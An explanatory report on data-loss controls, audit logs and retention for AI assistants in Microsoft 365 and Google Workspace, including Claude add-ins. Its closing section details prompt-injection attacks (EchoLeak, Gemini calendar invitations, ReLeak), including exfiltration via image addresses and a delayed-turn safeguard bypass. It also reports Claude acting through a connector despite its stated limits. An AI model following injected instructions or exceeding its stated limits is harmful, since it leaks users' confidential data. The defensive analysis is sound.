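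Some rules run on the employee's computer. Microsoft explains that endpoint DLP on Windows can stop an employee from pasting card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser, or show a warning that the employee can override. These rules can fail without anyone noticing. *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) describes a case in which the policy existed and the computer was enrolled, but a valid social security number still went through. Bertram advises administrators to test a paste and confirm that the log records a block.

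### When the event is a model reading a file

Classic data-loss prevention (DLP) rules mostly act when data is about to leave the organisation. When Copilot summarises a salary spreadsheet for a manager who could already open the file, nobody outside the company receives anything. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) described blocking the internal use of files as a new step for DLP.

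Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, gives the example of an analyst who can read a library of board papers because somebody added a project group to it three years ago. When the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarizes the papers. A DLP rule for Copilot would prevent the summary, but the analyst could still open the papers.

A DLP rule has to take effect before the model receives the text. According to Microsoft, Copilot checks the DLP policies before retrieving another file that a user refers to in a Word, Excel or PowerPoint prompt. If a policy covers that file's label, Copilot returns an apology instead of a summary.

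Since the analyst can still open the board papers, the rule mainly reduces the chance that confidential material turns up in answers and in documents made from those answers. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* also warns that without such policies, an attacker who takes over one account with a Copilot licence could use Copilot to find and extract the company's most sensitive content. The rule would slow this attacker, who could still open the files one at a time.

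### Four Microsoft controls compared

Bertram compares four ways to keep Copilot away from a file's content. This table combines his comparison with Microsoft's documentation:

| Control | What the assistant loses | What the user loses | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without the right to extract text | The file's content, though Copilot can still link to it | Copying text out of the file | Wherever the file goes |
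| Double Key Encryption | The file's content, because Microsoft cannot decrypt it alone | Any feature that needs Microsoft's servers to read the text | Wherever the file goes |
| DLP rule on the Copilot location | The file's content, though Copilot can still cite it | Copilot's help with that file | Copilot, Copilot Chat, Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Cowork |
| `BlockContentAnalysisServices` label setting | The file's content while the user works in certain apps | Text predictions, suggested replies, label recommendations and some DLP warnings | Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook |

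Microsoft's encryption includes usage rights that specify what each person may do with a file. `VIEW` lets a person read it and `EXTRACT` lets them copy from it. According to Microsoft, an AI app can return encrypted content only if the user has both rights. This also applies to a file stored outside the tenant, such as on a local disk, when the user opens it in an Office app. If a label encrypts a salary spreadsheet but grants managers both rights, Copilot can still summarise it for them. If HR withholds `EXTRACT`, Copilot can't summarise the spreadsheet, but managers can't copy a figure from it into a pay letter either, so this control suits a small number of files.

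Double Key Encryption requires two keys, one held by Microsoft and one in a key service that the customer runs. Microsoft can't read the file without the customer's key. The main drawback is that the customer has to keep the key service running. Customer Key and "bring your own key" are easily confused with Double Key Encryption because the customer also supplies or controls a key, but Microsoft's services can still use that key, and Copilot can return the content.

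The DLP rule disrupts users the least. To create one, an administrator starts from the Custom template, selects the Copilot location, chooses the labels and selects the action that prevents Copilot from processing content. Microsoft notes that choosing this location turns off every other location in the policy, so a company needs a separate policy for outgoing email. An administrator can also exempt particular people. In Microsoft's example, the rule stops Copilot from summarising documents about a merger for everyone except the group working on it.

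Until spring 2026, the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because the service behind Copilot's features in Office used a file's web address to look up its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would supply the label themselves, which extends the rule to files stored elsewhere, including on local disks. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June as the expected completion date. Microsoft's documentation from that spring still listed the old limit.

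Other limits remained, according to the same documentation. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. Copilot can also still cite a blocked file, so a spreadsheet title such as "Leeds redundancies March 2027" could reveal planned job cuts.

Microsoft says a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, reported much longer waits when he tested newer DLP features, including one for Copilot. An administrator who tests a new rule the same afternoon may therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

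`BlockContentAnalysisServices` is an advanced label setting that stops Office apps from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. It does not appear in the Purview portal, so administrators have to use PowerShell to set it or check for it. The setting originally blocked only some of the analysis features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but Microsoft extended it to all of them in mid-2026, as it announced in *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026). Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) recommends the setting for highly sensitive files that are scattered across many sites.

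The evidence conflicts on whether this setting stops Copilot Chat from using labelled content. Bertram quotes Microsoft saying that the content remains available in Copilot Chat and Teams. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* (2024) reported that Copilot's chat found a labelled document but could not open it in one test, and used such documents in another. Bertram cites the first result as support for Microsoft's statement, although it suggests the opposite. It is safer to assume that the setting does not protect a file from Copilot Chat.

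For the salary spreadsheet, the DLP rule is probably best because the managers keep full use of the file. Encryption without `EXTRACT` is better for a document that no AI tool supporting these rights should read, such as a list of planned dismissals. The label setting is hard to recommend on its own as long as Copilot Chat may ignore it.

### Rules for prompts and the licences they need

Employees can also type sensitive data into Copilot. Microsoft began previewing DLP for prompts in November 2025 and planned general availability for spring 2026. Copilot scans the typed text for sensitive information types, and the administrator chooses between two actions:

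- **Block the prompt.** Copilot does not answer and does not use the prompt to search company data or the web.
- **Block the web search.** Copilot answers from company data but does not send a query to an outside search service.

Suppose an HR employee asks Copilot to draft a visa letter and includes a passport number. Blocking the web search keeps the number from the search service but still lets Copilot draft the letter, whereas blocking the prompt stops the draft too. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data*, warns that confusing the two actions can lead a company to enforce the wrong one. Hoitingh adds in the November digest that a policy can use only one of them.

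Microsoft supplies a default policy for prompts in simulation mode, which shows what the policy would catch without blocking it. Its original notice, Microsoft (2025), said administrators had to create a new policy to enforce the rule, so a policy listed in the console may not block anything.

The two kinds of rule need different licences. Microsoft said prompt rules would be available to all tenants with Copilot, including those on its cheaper E1 and E3 plans. Rules that block labelled files and emails require an E5-level plan or an add-on, according to Bertram's October 2026 summary of Microsoft's service description. A company on E3 with no add-on can therefore stop an employee from typing a card number into Copilot, but it can't use a DLP rule to keep Copilot from reading a labelled spreadsheet.

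### What employees see when a rule blocks Copilot

Copilot used to show different messages depending on which rule had blocked it. In July 2026, Microsoft replaced them with one standard message explaining that an organisational policy had restricted some content (Microsoft, 2026). The same message covers labelled files, sensitive prompts and a separate rule against using outside emails for grounding, which is a defence against hidden instructions.

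The message ends with a link, which until recently always led to a Microsoft page. By November, companies could choose the destination (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). HR could link to a page that explains why Copilot doesn't use salary files and whom to ask for help. This should reduce helpdesk calls, since an employee who gets an incomplete answer may otherwise assume Copilot is broken.

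### Gaps that remained in December 2026

DLP for Copilot depends heavily on labels, and files without them can pass unnoticed. It also checks the text an employee types into a prompt, but not the contents of files uploaded with it. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft announced that Purview would detect sensitive data in unlabelled files that Copilot retrieves, and that prompt rules would extend to attachments and linked files.

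Neither remedy was ready when Information security and compliance published *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* on 1 December 2026. Hoitingh wrote that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until the preview arrived, and expected most of the Ignite features to enter public preview in January 2027. He also warned that Microsoft's improvements to its built-in sensitive information types could change what existing rules match, and advised companies to retest their rules afterwards.

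Data-loss prevention (DLP) coverage for Cowork is approaching that for Copilot. In September Microsoft (2026) listed DLP for Cowork as in development, and by November the Copilot policy location covered Cowork. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reported a planned control for unlabelled files, estimated for January 2027. The control would work on files that Purview had already classified, so older files might need a scan first.

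The Copilot location does not cover third-party add-ins such as Claude for Word, whose traffic a later section follows.

### Google's equivalents

Google's Drive DLP also scans files for patterns. A rule can warn an employee who tries to share a matching file outside the company, or block the sharing. Neither action stops Gemini from summarising the file for a colleague, because no outside sharing takes place.

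A Drive DLP rule can also apply information rights management (IRM), which turns off downloading, printing and copying. Gemini does not retrieve files for users restricted in this way. The basic restriction applies only to viewers and commenters, so Gemini may still use the file for someone who can edit it. As of 2025, administrators could use a DLP rule to extend the restriction to editors.

Client-side encryption is Google's closest match to Double Key Encryption. The employee's browser encrypts the file before sending it to Google, using a key from a service that Google does not control. Gemini can't read the file, but Google can't search its text or scan it for DLP either.

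Using IRM to keep Gemini away from a salary spreadsheet also stops the managers from copying from it, much as Microsoft's encryption would. Microsoft's DLP rule for Copilot lets them keep copying, but it relies on Copilot to apply the rule correctly.

### The Copilot fault of January and February 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails with confidential labels, even though they had DLP policies to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

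Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service advisory of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. On 10 February Microsoft said it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by its next update on 24 February.

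The same article shows how the rule should work. After the fix reached his tenant, the author sent himself a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The author argued that Microsoft should have caught the fault before release, since confidential messages end up in Sent Items and the folder is easy to test. He considered the fault less serious in Drafts because nobody else has seen those messages.

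Microsoft publicly replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", as Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. The reply fits the known facts, because Copilot was reading the user's own sent messages and drafts, and no outsider gained access to a mailbox.

But customers used the rule to stop Copilot from processing certain content for people who could already read it, and in two folders it failed to do that. A manager who asked for a summary of the week's work could have received a sentence from a confidential email and pasted it into a report without recognising its source.

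The policy would have looked correct in the administrator's console throughout. A company can test for this kind of failure by keeping a harmless labelled message in each main mail folder and regularly asking Copilot about it.

### Why changed text escapes a pattern

Pattern matching works best on data that has to stay exact, such as card numbers, because a model that repeats them will usually do so in a form that a rule can detect. It is less reliable for plans, opinions and business secrets, which keep their value when reworded.

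A rule that blocks outgoing email containing the phrase "proposed redundancies" would miss an AI assistant's summary of the plan if the summary said instead that the Leeds office will lose about a tenth of its staff by spring. A Spanish translation would also pass, unless the administrator had added the Spanish words to the rule. People have always been able to reword a document, but a language model does it whenever someone asks for a summary, often when nobody intends to avoid a rule.

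Purview also has trainable classifiers, which learn to recognise a type of document from examples and can tolerate some rewording, but not every Purview control supports them. According to Bertram's tutorial on browser pastes, only sensitive information types trigger the paste block, so a classifier would not stop someone from pasting the summary into an outside AI site.

An agent can move further from the original wording with each step. Given the redundancy plan and a request to deal with the Leeds lease, it might:

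1. read the plan and note the number of jobs that will go;
2. work out how many desks the office will need;
3. email the landlord to ask about giving up the second floor in April.

The email contains no names, no salaries and no mention of redundancies, but the landlord could still infer from it that redundancies are planned, before staff have been told. A rule that checks only the email finds nothing to match. To detect the problem, it would need information showing that the request came from a confidential file.

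The agent may also act through a channel that the rules don't cover. A respondent on Microsoft's question-and-answer site considered whether DLP would stop Copilot from fetching a OneDrive file and uploading it to an outside website through an automated browser. The documents cited in the answer described controls on prompts and labelled files, but not on that kind of browser action.

Sensitivity labels can preserve some information about the sources of an AI-generated file. Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label among the data it used, according to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026). When he asked Copilot to turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, the report was automatically labelled "Highly Confidential". A DLP rule based on labels could then stop someone from emailing the report, regardless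 of its wording or language.

Inheritance can label too much, since a harmless meeting agenda drawn partly from a confidential file receives that file's label. It also works only if the original had a label, and the label applies to the new file as a whole rather than to individual sentences. The rule would catch the email to the Leeds landlord only if the agent carried the label from the plan through its notes and calculations to the message.

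## Where document text is sent and what the logs record

Every AI add-in must send some text to a computer that runs a model. The computer's operator may keep a copy of the text, and the operator's records may be the best evidence of what the add-in sent.

### Three routes to a model

Text from a contract can stay within the office supplier's service, go to an outside AI company, or pass through a cloud account or gateway that the customer controls. A gateway is a server that receives an organisation's AI requests and forwards them to a model supplier. The Claude add-ins can use either of the last two routes, and the employee sees the same panel either way.

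| Route | Who processes the text | Where to look for records |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot or Gemini | Microsoft or Google, and any subprocessor in use | The suite's audit and retention tools |
| Claude add-in with a Claude account | Anthropic | Anthropic's Compliance API, the employee's device and an optional export |
| Claude add-in through the customer's cloud account | Usually the cloud provider, sometimes Anthropic | The cloud account's logs and an optional export |
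| Claude add-in through a gateway | The gateway's operator and the model supplier behind it | The gateway's logs and an optional export |

Different terms can apply to data even when it stays within one suite. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes Copilot, Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's arrangement with Anthropic as three separate regimes for handling data. A promise about how long Azure OpenAI keeps prompts may therefore not apply to Copilot.

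A company that uses Claude through its own cloud account and wants to keep its contracts away from Anthropic also has to check who hosts the model. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude for M365 with third-party platforms* states that Anthropic has no access to prompts or answers in a customer's Amazon or Google account. In Microsoft Foundry, if Azure hosts the model, prompts and answers stay in Azure unless Anthropic's safety systems flag them. If Anthropic hosts it, they go to Anthropic's infrastructure. Google Cloud also offers a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor for it.

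The add-in's built-in web search can also send words from the document outside the chosen route, because Anthropic's search provider handles the queries. Administrators can turn this search off and connect a search tool inside their own network.

Retention also depends on the model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for some of its models, including Claude Fable 5.2, wherever customers use them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

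Choosing a route for the company does not stop an employee from signing in to the add-in with a personal Claude account. The add-in needs `api.anthropic.com` when someone signs in with a Claude account, but usually not when it uses the customer's cloud or gateway. A company that uses its own cloud or gateway could block that address to help prevent personal sign-ins, as long as none of its other tools need the address.

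### What Pluto Security found in the requests

Pluto Security, which sells services for adopting AI tools securely, examined the Claude add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint after their general release in May 2026. Its researchers attached developer tools to the Claude panel so that they could read the requests it sent. They tested Word in three steps:

1. They planted five marker values in a document with eight sections. One was a random string in the last paragraph.
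2. They asked Claude, "What's 47 times 23?"
3. They looked for the markers in the captured request.

All five were there. The add-in had sent the whole document as plain text, in a part of the request called `doc_state`. The question had nothing to do with the document, so the add-in had not selected text to help answer it.

Excel first sent only sheet names and the number of rows and columns, and PowerPoint first sent only slide IDs and layout names. When a question required the content, the model called a tool to fetch it, such as `get_range_as_csv` for a range of cells. The arithmetic question sent no cell contents from a confidential workbook, although a sheet name such as "Leeds redundancies" could still reveal confidential information.

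The test is convincing evidence of how the Word add-in worked at the time. It does not show how the add-in handles a document too long for the model to read at once, or whether Anthropic has changed the design since. In December 2026 Anthropic said that the add-in sends the content Claude reads from the document, but that statement does not specify how much is sent with each prompt. Pluto Security has a commercial interest in such findings, but its method is easy to repeat, and it estimates that the setup takes about five minutes.

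Employees who are careful about what they paste into a chatbot may still send an entire board paper by opening it in Word and asking the add-in for a synonym. The add-in's panel showed no warning of this when the researchers tested it.

Microsoft's DLP rules for Copilot do not cover this traffic, but as of December 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can block chosen sensitivity labels. Claude then will not work with a document that has a blocked label, or one whose label it cannot read. This control is still in beta for Word.

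### Limits that existed only as instructions

Pluto Security also read the standing instructions that the add-ins sent to the model. For Excel and PowerPoint, these told Claude that it could not send emails or messages or connect to outside services. But the same requests included the connectors the user had set up elsewhere in Claude, which gave it tools to draft an email in Gmail, create an event in Google Calendar and send a message in Slack.

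In PowerPoint, a tester asked Claude to send a calendar invitation. Claude declined and offered to make a slide that looked like one. The tester then asked whether it had a calendar connector, and Claude found the connector and went ahead.

Telling a model not to do something makes the action less likely but doesn't prevent it. To enforce the limit, the software would have had to omit the connectors from the request or reject Claude's attempts to use them. A company that doesn't want PowerPoint to reach Slack should therefore remove or restrict the connector.

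According to Pluto Security, Anthropic replied that the add-ins were working as designed and that the instructions were product guidance, not a security control. The researchers accepted this but argued that ordinary users would not understand the consequences. Anthropic's reply is reasonable for the case the researchers tested, since the user wanted the invitation. It also means administrators should not treat Claude's description of what it can't do as evidence that a control exists.

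### What Anthropic's records cover

The researchers wrote that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic recorded the add-ins' traffic. Microsoft's audit tools missed it because the requests went straight to Anthropic. In March, TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Claude Now Connects Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint Workflows* (2026) reported that add-in activity was missing from Anthropic's Enterprise audit logs, Compliance API and data exports. In April, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* confirmed the same gap in the audit logs and Compliance API for Word, and Anthropic still described it in July.

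By 2 December 2026, compliance staff could retrieve Word sessions through the Compliance API, and Anthropic provides the same coverage for Excel. The Enterprise audit logs still do not include these sessions.

Anthropic describes a session transcript as the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their results. This is enough to follow most conversations. Transcripts are available only to Enterprise customers that have enabled the API, so a company can't use them to review what an employee did in the add-in with a personal account.

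Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, which is separate from the Word add-in, fetches files through Microsoft Graph. AdminDroid, which sells Microsoft 365 reporting tools, says that Microsoft's Purview audit logs record each request. The logs may therefore show Claude fetching a contract through the connector, but not the Word add-in sending the same contract to Anthropic.

### How long the copies last

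The text of one conversation can exist in several places, each with its own retention period:

| Copy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers on Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Local session transcripts in the Compliance API | Six years by default, or the organisation's own limit if it has set one |
| Chat history on the employee's device | The 50 most recent conversations in each Office app, as of July 2026 |
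| "Claude Log" sheet in an Excel workbook, if the employee turns it on | Until someone deletes the sheet |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. According to Anthropic's pages for Word and Excel, the 30-day limit applies and the add-ins do not follow an organisation's custom retention settings. But Anthropic also counts the Office add-ins as local sessions, whose transcripts it keeps for six years unless the organisation has chosen another period. A company with a legal duty to delete data should ask Anthropic which period applies to its add-in transcripts. The shorter period could be a problem for a company with a duty to keep data, because the Compliance API cannot return transcripts that Anthropic has already deleted.

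Anthropic may keep data from personal accounts longer. Pluto Security pointed out that Anthropic's consumer policy lets it retain data for five years and use it in training if Pro and Max users turn on "Help improve Claude". Pluto Security also found that Anthropic had not explained how this policy fits with the 30-day limit for the add-ins.

The history stored on the device is convenient for the employee but unreliable as evidence. Anthropic's *Data storage and retention* said in July that administrators cannot set a retention period for it. Employees can clear it, though this does not delete Anthropic's copy. Some Windows users also found their history missing after Microsoft's September and October updates, because Office opened the add-in with a new, empty storage folder.

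According to Anthropic, the add-in also writes a random identifier and a reference to itself into each Word, Excel or PowerPoint file in which someone opens the panel. These contain no conversation text, but they stay in the file, so a supplier who receives a contract could discover that somebody had used Claude with it.

### The OpenTelemetry export

Enterprise customers, and those using their own cloud or gateway, can also send records of add-in activity to a server they run, called a collector. The records use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does. Anthropic announced this option when the add-ins became generally available. Pluto Security's statement that no log recorded the traffic was true of the audit logs it named, but a company that had set up a collector would have had a record.

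Each employee request produces a group of timed records called spans:

| Span | What it records |
|---|---|
| `agent.query` | The prompt and the address of the open document |
| `agent.stream` | A call to the model, including the model's name |
| `agent.tool_execution` | A tool's input and output, and whether it needed approval when it started |
| `agent.compaction` | That the add-in summarised a long conversation to make room |
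| `file.upload` | The size and type of an attached file |

These records can be as confidential as the documents. In Outlook, tool outputs can include emails, attachments and colleagues' calendar entries. Tool inputs include the emails Claude drafts, even those the employee never sends. If a manager asks Claude to draft a dismissal letter and then decides against it, the draft is still in the collector, where a technician with no access to the manager's mailbox might read it. Anthropic advises customers to treat the collector as containing prompts and document content when they decide who may use it and how long to keep the data.

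As of December 2026, according to Anthropic, the export in a normal setup also omits Claude's replies, its multiple-choice questions to the user and the user's answers to them. The add-in cuts off each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters. Administrators can raise this limit to 32,000, but some storage systems discard the whole entry if it is too large. Every connector tool appears under the same name, `mcp_tool`, so the name does not show whether Claude used Slack or Gmail.

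Anthropic's description of the export has changed. In July, *Security, admin auditability, and analytics* said the export included response content. In August, *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* said the export provided a "complete, ordered transcript", but also said that replies were missing. A company that planned its records around either statement should check what its collector has received.

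The approval field is easy to misread:

- **`manual`** means that the add-in required approval before the tool ran.
- **`auto_accept`** means that the add-in required no approval when the tool started.
- **`deferred`** applies to six tools that can start without approval, some of which may ask for it later.

One of those six tools, `execute_office_js`, runs scripts Claude writes. A reviewer who searches only for `auto_accept` to find changes nobody approved will miss these scripts in both "Ask before edits" and "Accept all edits" modes.

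A faulty collector address can stop the export without anyone noticing. If the address contains a password or leaves out `https://`, for example, the add-in sends no traces or logs. The employee sees no message, and the panel's only warning appears in the browser's developer console. Administrators should send a test prompt after each change and confirm that the collector receives it.

When the add-in runs through the customer's own cloud or gateway, the spans often do not identify the user, and their session ID does not appear in the provider's logs. To find the user, an investigator has to look up the request ID from the export in the gateway's or cloud provider's log. This works only if that log keeps the ID and identifies each user, which is not possible from a token the whole company shares. Administrators can avoid the problem by configuring the add-in to label each person's spans.

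### What Microsoft and Google record

Copilot's records are easier to connect because the prompts and the files belong to the same tenant. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, Purview audit logs show when and where someone used Copilot and which items it accessed, including their sensitivity labels. The logs don't include the text of prompts and answers, so an investigator who needs it has to use another source. According to Cloudscout's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025), Microsoft began releasing an export interface in June 2025 that supplies prompts, answers and information about the resources Copilot used. The interface requires a Copilot licence.

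Software flaws can make audit logs unreliable. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed one that could leave gaps in Copilot's audit log.

A list of accessed files can show that Copilot opened a salary spreadsheet before answering a question about pay, but not which rows Copilot used or whether the spreadsheet affected the answer.

Google Vault, which companies use to keep and search their data for legal and compliance purposes, can preserve Gemini conversations. In the Gemini app, employees can delete past conversations and start temporary chats, which work like a browser's private mode. Administrators could not control either feature until June 2026.

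*Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that administrators can now turn temporary chats and deletion on or off for the whole organisation, a department or a group. The settings began to appear on 15 June, and Google planned to start enforcing them around 21 June. Both features stay on unless an administrator turns them off.

When an employee deletes a chat, Vault's retention rules keep a copy for the company. Without such rules, the company may lose the chat. Companies that depend on Vault should either test whether their rules preserve temporary chats or turn those chats off.

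A preserved conversation contains the employee's questions and Gemini's answers, but it is not a complete record of the emails and files Gemini searched. If Gemini gave a wrong figure, an investigator might have the answer in Vault and still need to find the document it came from.

### Can an investigator reconstruct an agent's action?

Suppose an employee opens a supplier's contract in Word and asks Claude to "deal with the open points". Claude uses a connector to post a message that reveals the highest price the company would pay, and the supplier has access to the Slack channel where it appears. An investigator wants to know what led Claude to post it.

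The first steps are fairly easy for an Enterprise customer with both the Compliance API and a collector. The transcript identifies the conversation and contains the prompt, the replies and the tool calls. The export adds the time, the model and the content of the Slack message, up to the character limit. If the approval field is `manual` and the tool succeeded, the employee presumably approved the message. If the field is `auto_accept`, the employee may have previously chosen to always allow that connector.

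Finding out what Claude had read is harder. The export gives the document's address, but the contract may have changed since Claude read it. If the Word add-in still sends the whole document with the prompt, as it did in Pluto Security's test, Claude did not need a tool to read it, so there may be no tool output containing the text. Anthropic's August list of exported fields did not include one for the document body. The investigator would have to recover the version Claude read from the file's history.

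Excel could send less data but leave better evidence in the export. Claude fetches cells with a tool, so the export includes the cells it received, again up to the character limit.

When a conversation gets long, the add-in summarises earlier messages to make room, and Claude continues from the summary. The fields Anthropic listed in August recorded how much shorter the conversation became but not the text of the summary, which leaves another gap. A sentence from an email could keep influencing Claude through the summary after the email itself had dropped out of the conversation.

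None of these records identifies the passage that caused the action. A model processes the prompt, the contract and its standing instructions together, and the logs do not measure how much each contributed. Claude's explanation is not reliable evidence either, since it may be plausible but have little to do with what happened. The investigator can instead repeat the request several times with a suspicious paragraph and several times without it. If Claude posts the price in most runs with the paragraph and in none without it, the paragraph probably contributed to the action. The comparison requires the same model, the same earlier conversation and a test copy of the Slack channel.

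Someone investigating a Copilot answer would start with a list of the files Copilot accessed, which narrows the search but leaves the same problem. Records of other agents depend partly on their developers. Microsoft defines fields for calls to the agent, tool use and messages, which agents can send to Agent 365, its service for managing agents. Microsoft's development kit fills in these fields automatically, but developers who connect directly have to supply each one themselves.

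A company that needs stronger evidence could send the add-in's requests through its own gateway and store them in full. An investigator could then see everything the add-in sent to Claude, including any document text. The company would also have a second copy of every contract, board paper and salary spreadsheet that employees had used with Claude, and would have to protect that copy as carefully as the originals.

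## Hidden instructions in emails and documents

An attacker can use prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text it reads as instructions, without having an account with the company or access to its systems. Security researchers have used it to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data and Gemini delete calendar events. Both assistants were working under the user's sign-in.

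### Why a model confuses content with instructions

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise the week's email, the software combines the supplier's standing instructions, the employee's request and the fetched emails into one long text for the model. The model has no reliable way to tell which parts of that text came from the employee and which came from a stranger's email.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no fixed format that software could check in the same way. A sentence such as "please send the figures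 to the auditors" might be an instruction, a quotation from an old message or a clause in a contract.

Suppliers can put markers around outside content and train models to give it less authority. This makes an injection less likely to succeed, but the model still processes the markers and the content as one text.

An injection can therefore make an approved app with correct scopes act against its user, as in the earlier example of the meeting scheduler. Access checks verify which account is making the request and what that account may open, but not whether the instruction came from the employee or from an outside email.

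### The three conditions for theft

Willison identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system:

| Condition | Examples in an office suite |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | Mailboxes, shared files, chats |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Emails from outside, suppliers' contracts, calendar invitations, web pages |
| A way to send data out | Sending email, loading an image from a website, displaying a link, calling an outside tool |

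An assistant that lacks any one of these can't be used to steal data this way. But a useful office assistant often has all three, and a mailbox connector that can both read and send email provides all three by itself. Employees can also combine all three by accident when they add connectors from different suppliers, because each supplier can secure only its own product.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, a security research team, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that met all three conditions, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025) disclosed it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct how the data moved:

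1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal business request.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot fetched the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's app tried to display the image and automatically requested that address.
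5. A Microsoft Teams service passed the request to the attacker's server, which received the details as part of the address.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

The attack got past three defences. Microsoft's filter for injected text did not detect the wording. Another filter removed ordinary links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. Copilot also blocked images from unapproved websites, but the Teams service was on the approved list and could fetch content from other addresses.

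Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

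Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant through emails, shared files and calendar invitations. They used only their own accounts. An attack through an invitation worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the user's settings, it could appear in the calendar before the user responded.
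2. The user asked Gemini about the week's events.
3. Gemini's calendar agent read the titles and passed them to the main model, which plans what to do next.
4. The main model followed the instructions, in some cases only after the user's next message, such as "thanks".

The delay got around one of Google's safeguards. Only the main model could start Gemini's specialised agents, so the calendar agent could not start another one directly. But the main model kept the invitation's title in the conversation and could act on it at the next turn. One invitation used this to make the agent for home devices open a window. Other demonstrations deleted calendar events, started a Zoom video call and, on Android phones, sent data out through the web browser.

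The three conditions apply to data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do damage even if it has no way to send data out, for example by deleting an event.

The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They used their own scoring system and assessed the threats to private individuals, so the ratings do not transfer directly to companies. For example, they rated a deleted calendar event as a minor harm because the user can put it back, but a company might lose more if the deletion caused it to miss a meeting with a regulator.

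Google received the findings on 22 February 2025. It responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. The researchers estimated that defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

### Which condition each defence removes

| Defence | Condition it targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for injected text | Untrusted content | They miss unfamiliar wording |
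| Marking outside text as untrusted | Untrusted content | The model may follow the text anyway |
| Keeping outside email out of grounding | Untrusted content | Files and other sources remain |
| Narrower scopes and file permissions | Private data | The assistant can help with less |
| Blocking links and images | A way to send data out | Attackers can look for another route |
| User confirmation | A way to send data out, and harmful changes | People may approve without checking |

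According to Willison, suppliers have fixed almost all such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. Copilot's history shows the limits of this approach. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024 that let an email make Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but EchoLeak then used an image instead of a link. In June 2026, TechRadar reported another repaired flaw, SearchLeak, which needed one click and sent data out through Microsoft's Bing search engine.

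On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, all of which began with an email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had documented that the environment running this code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks.

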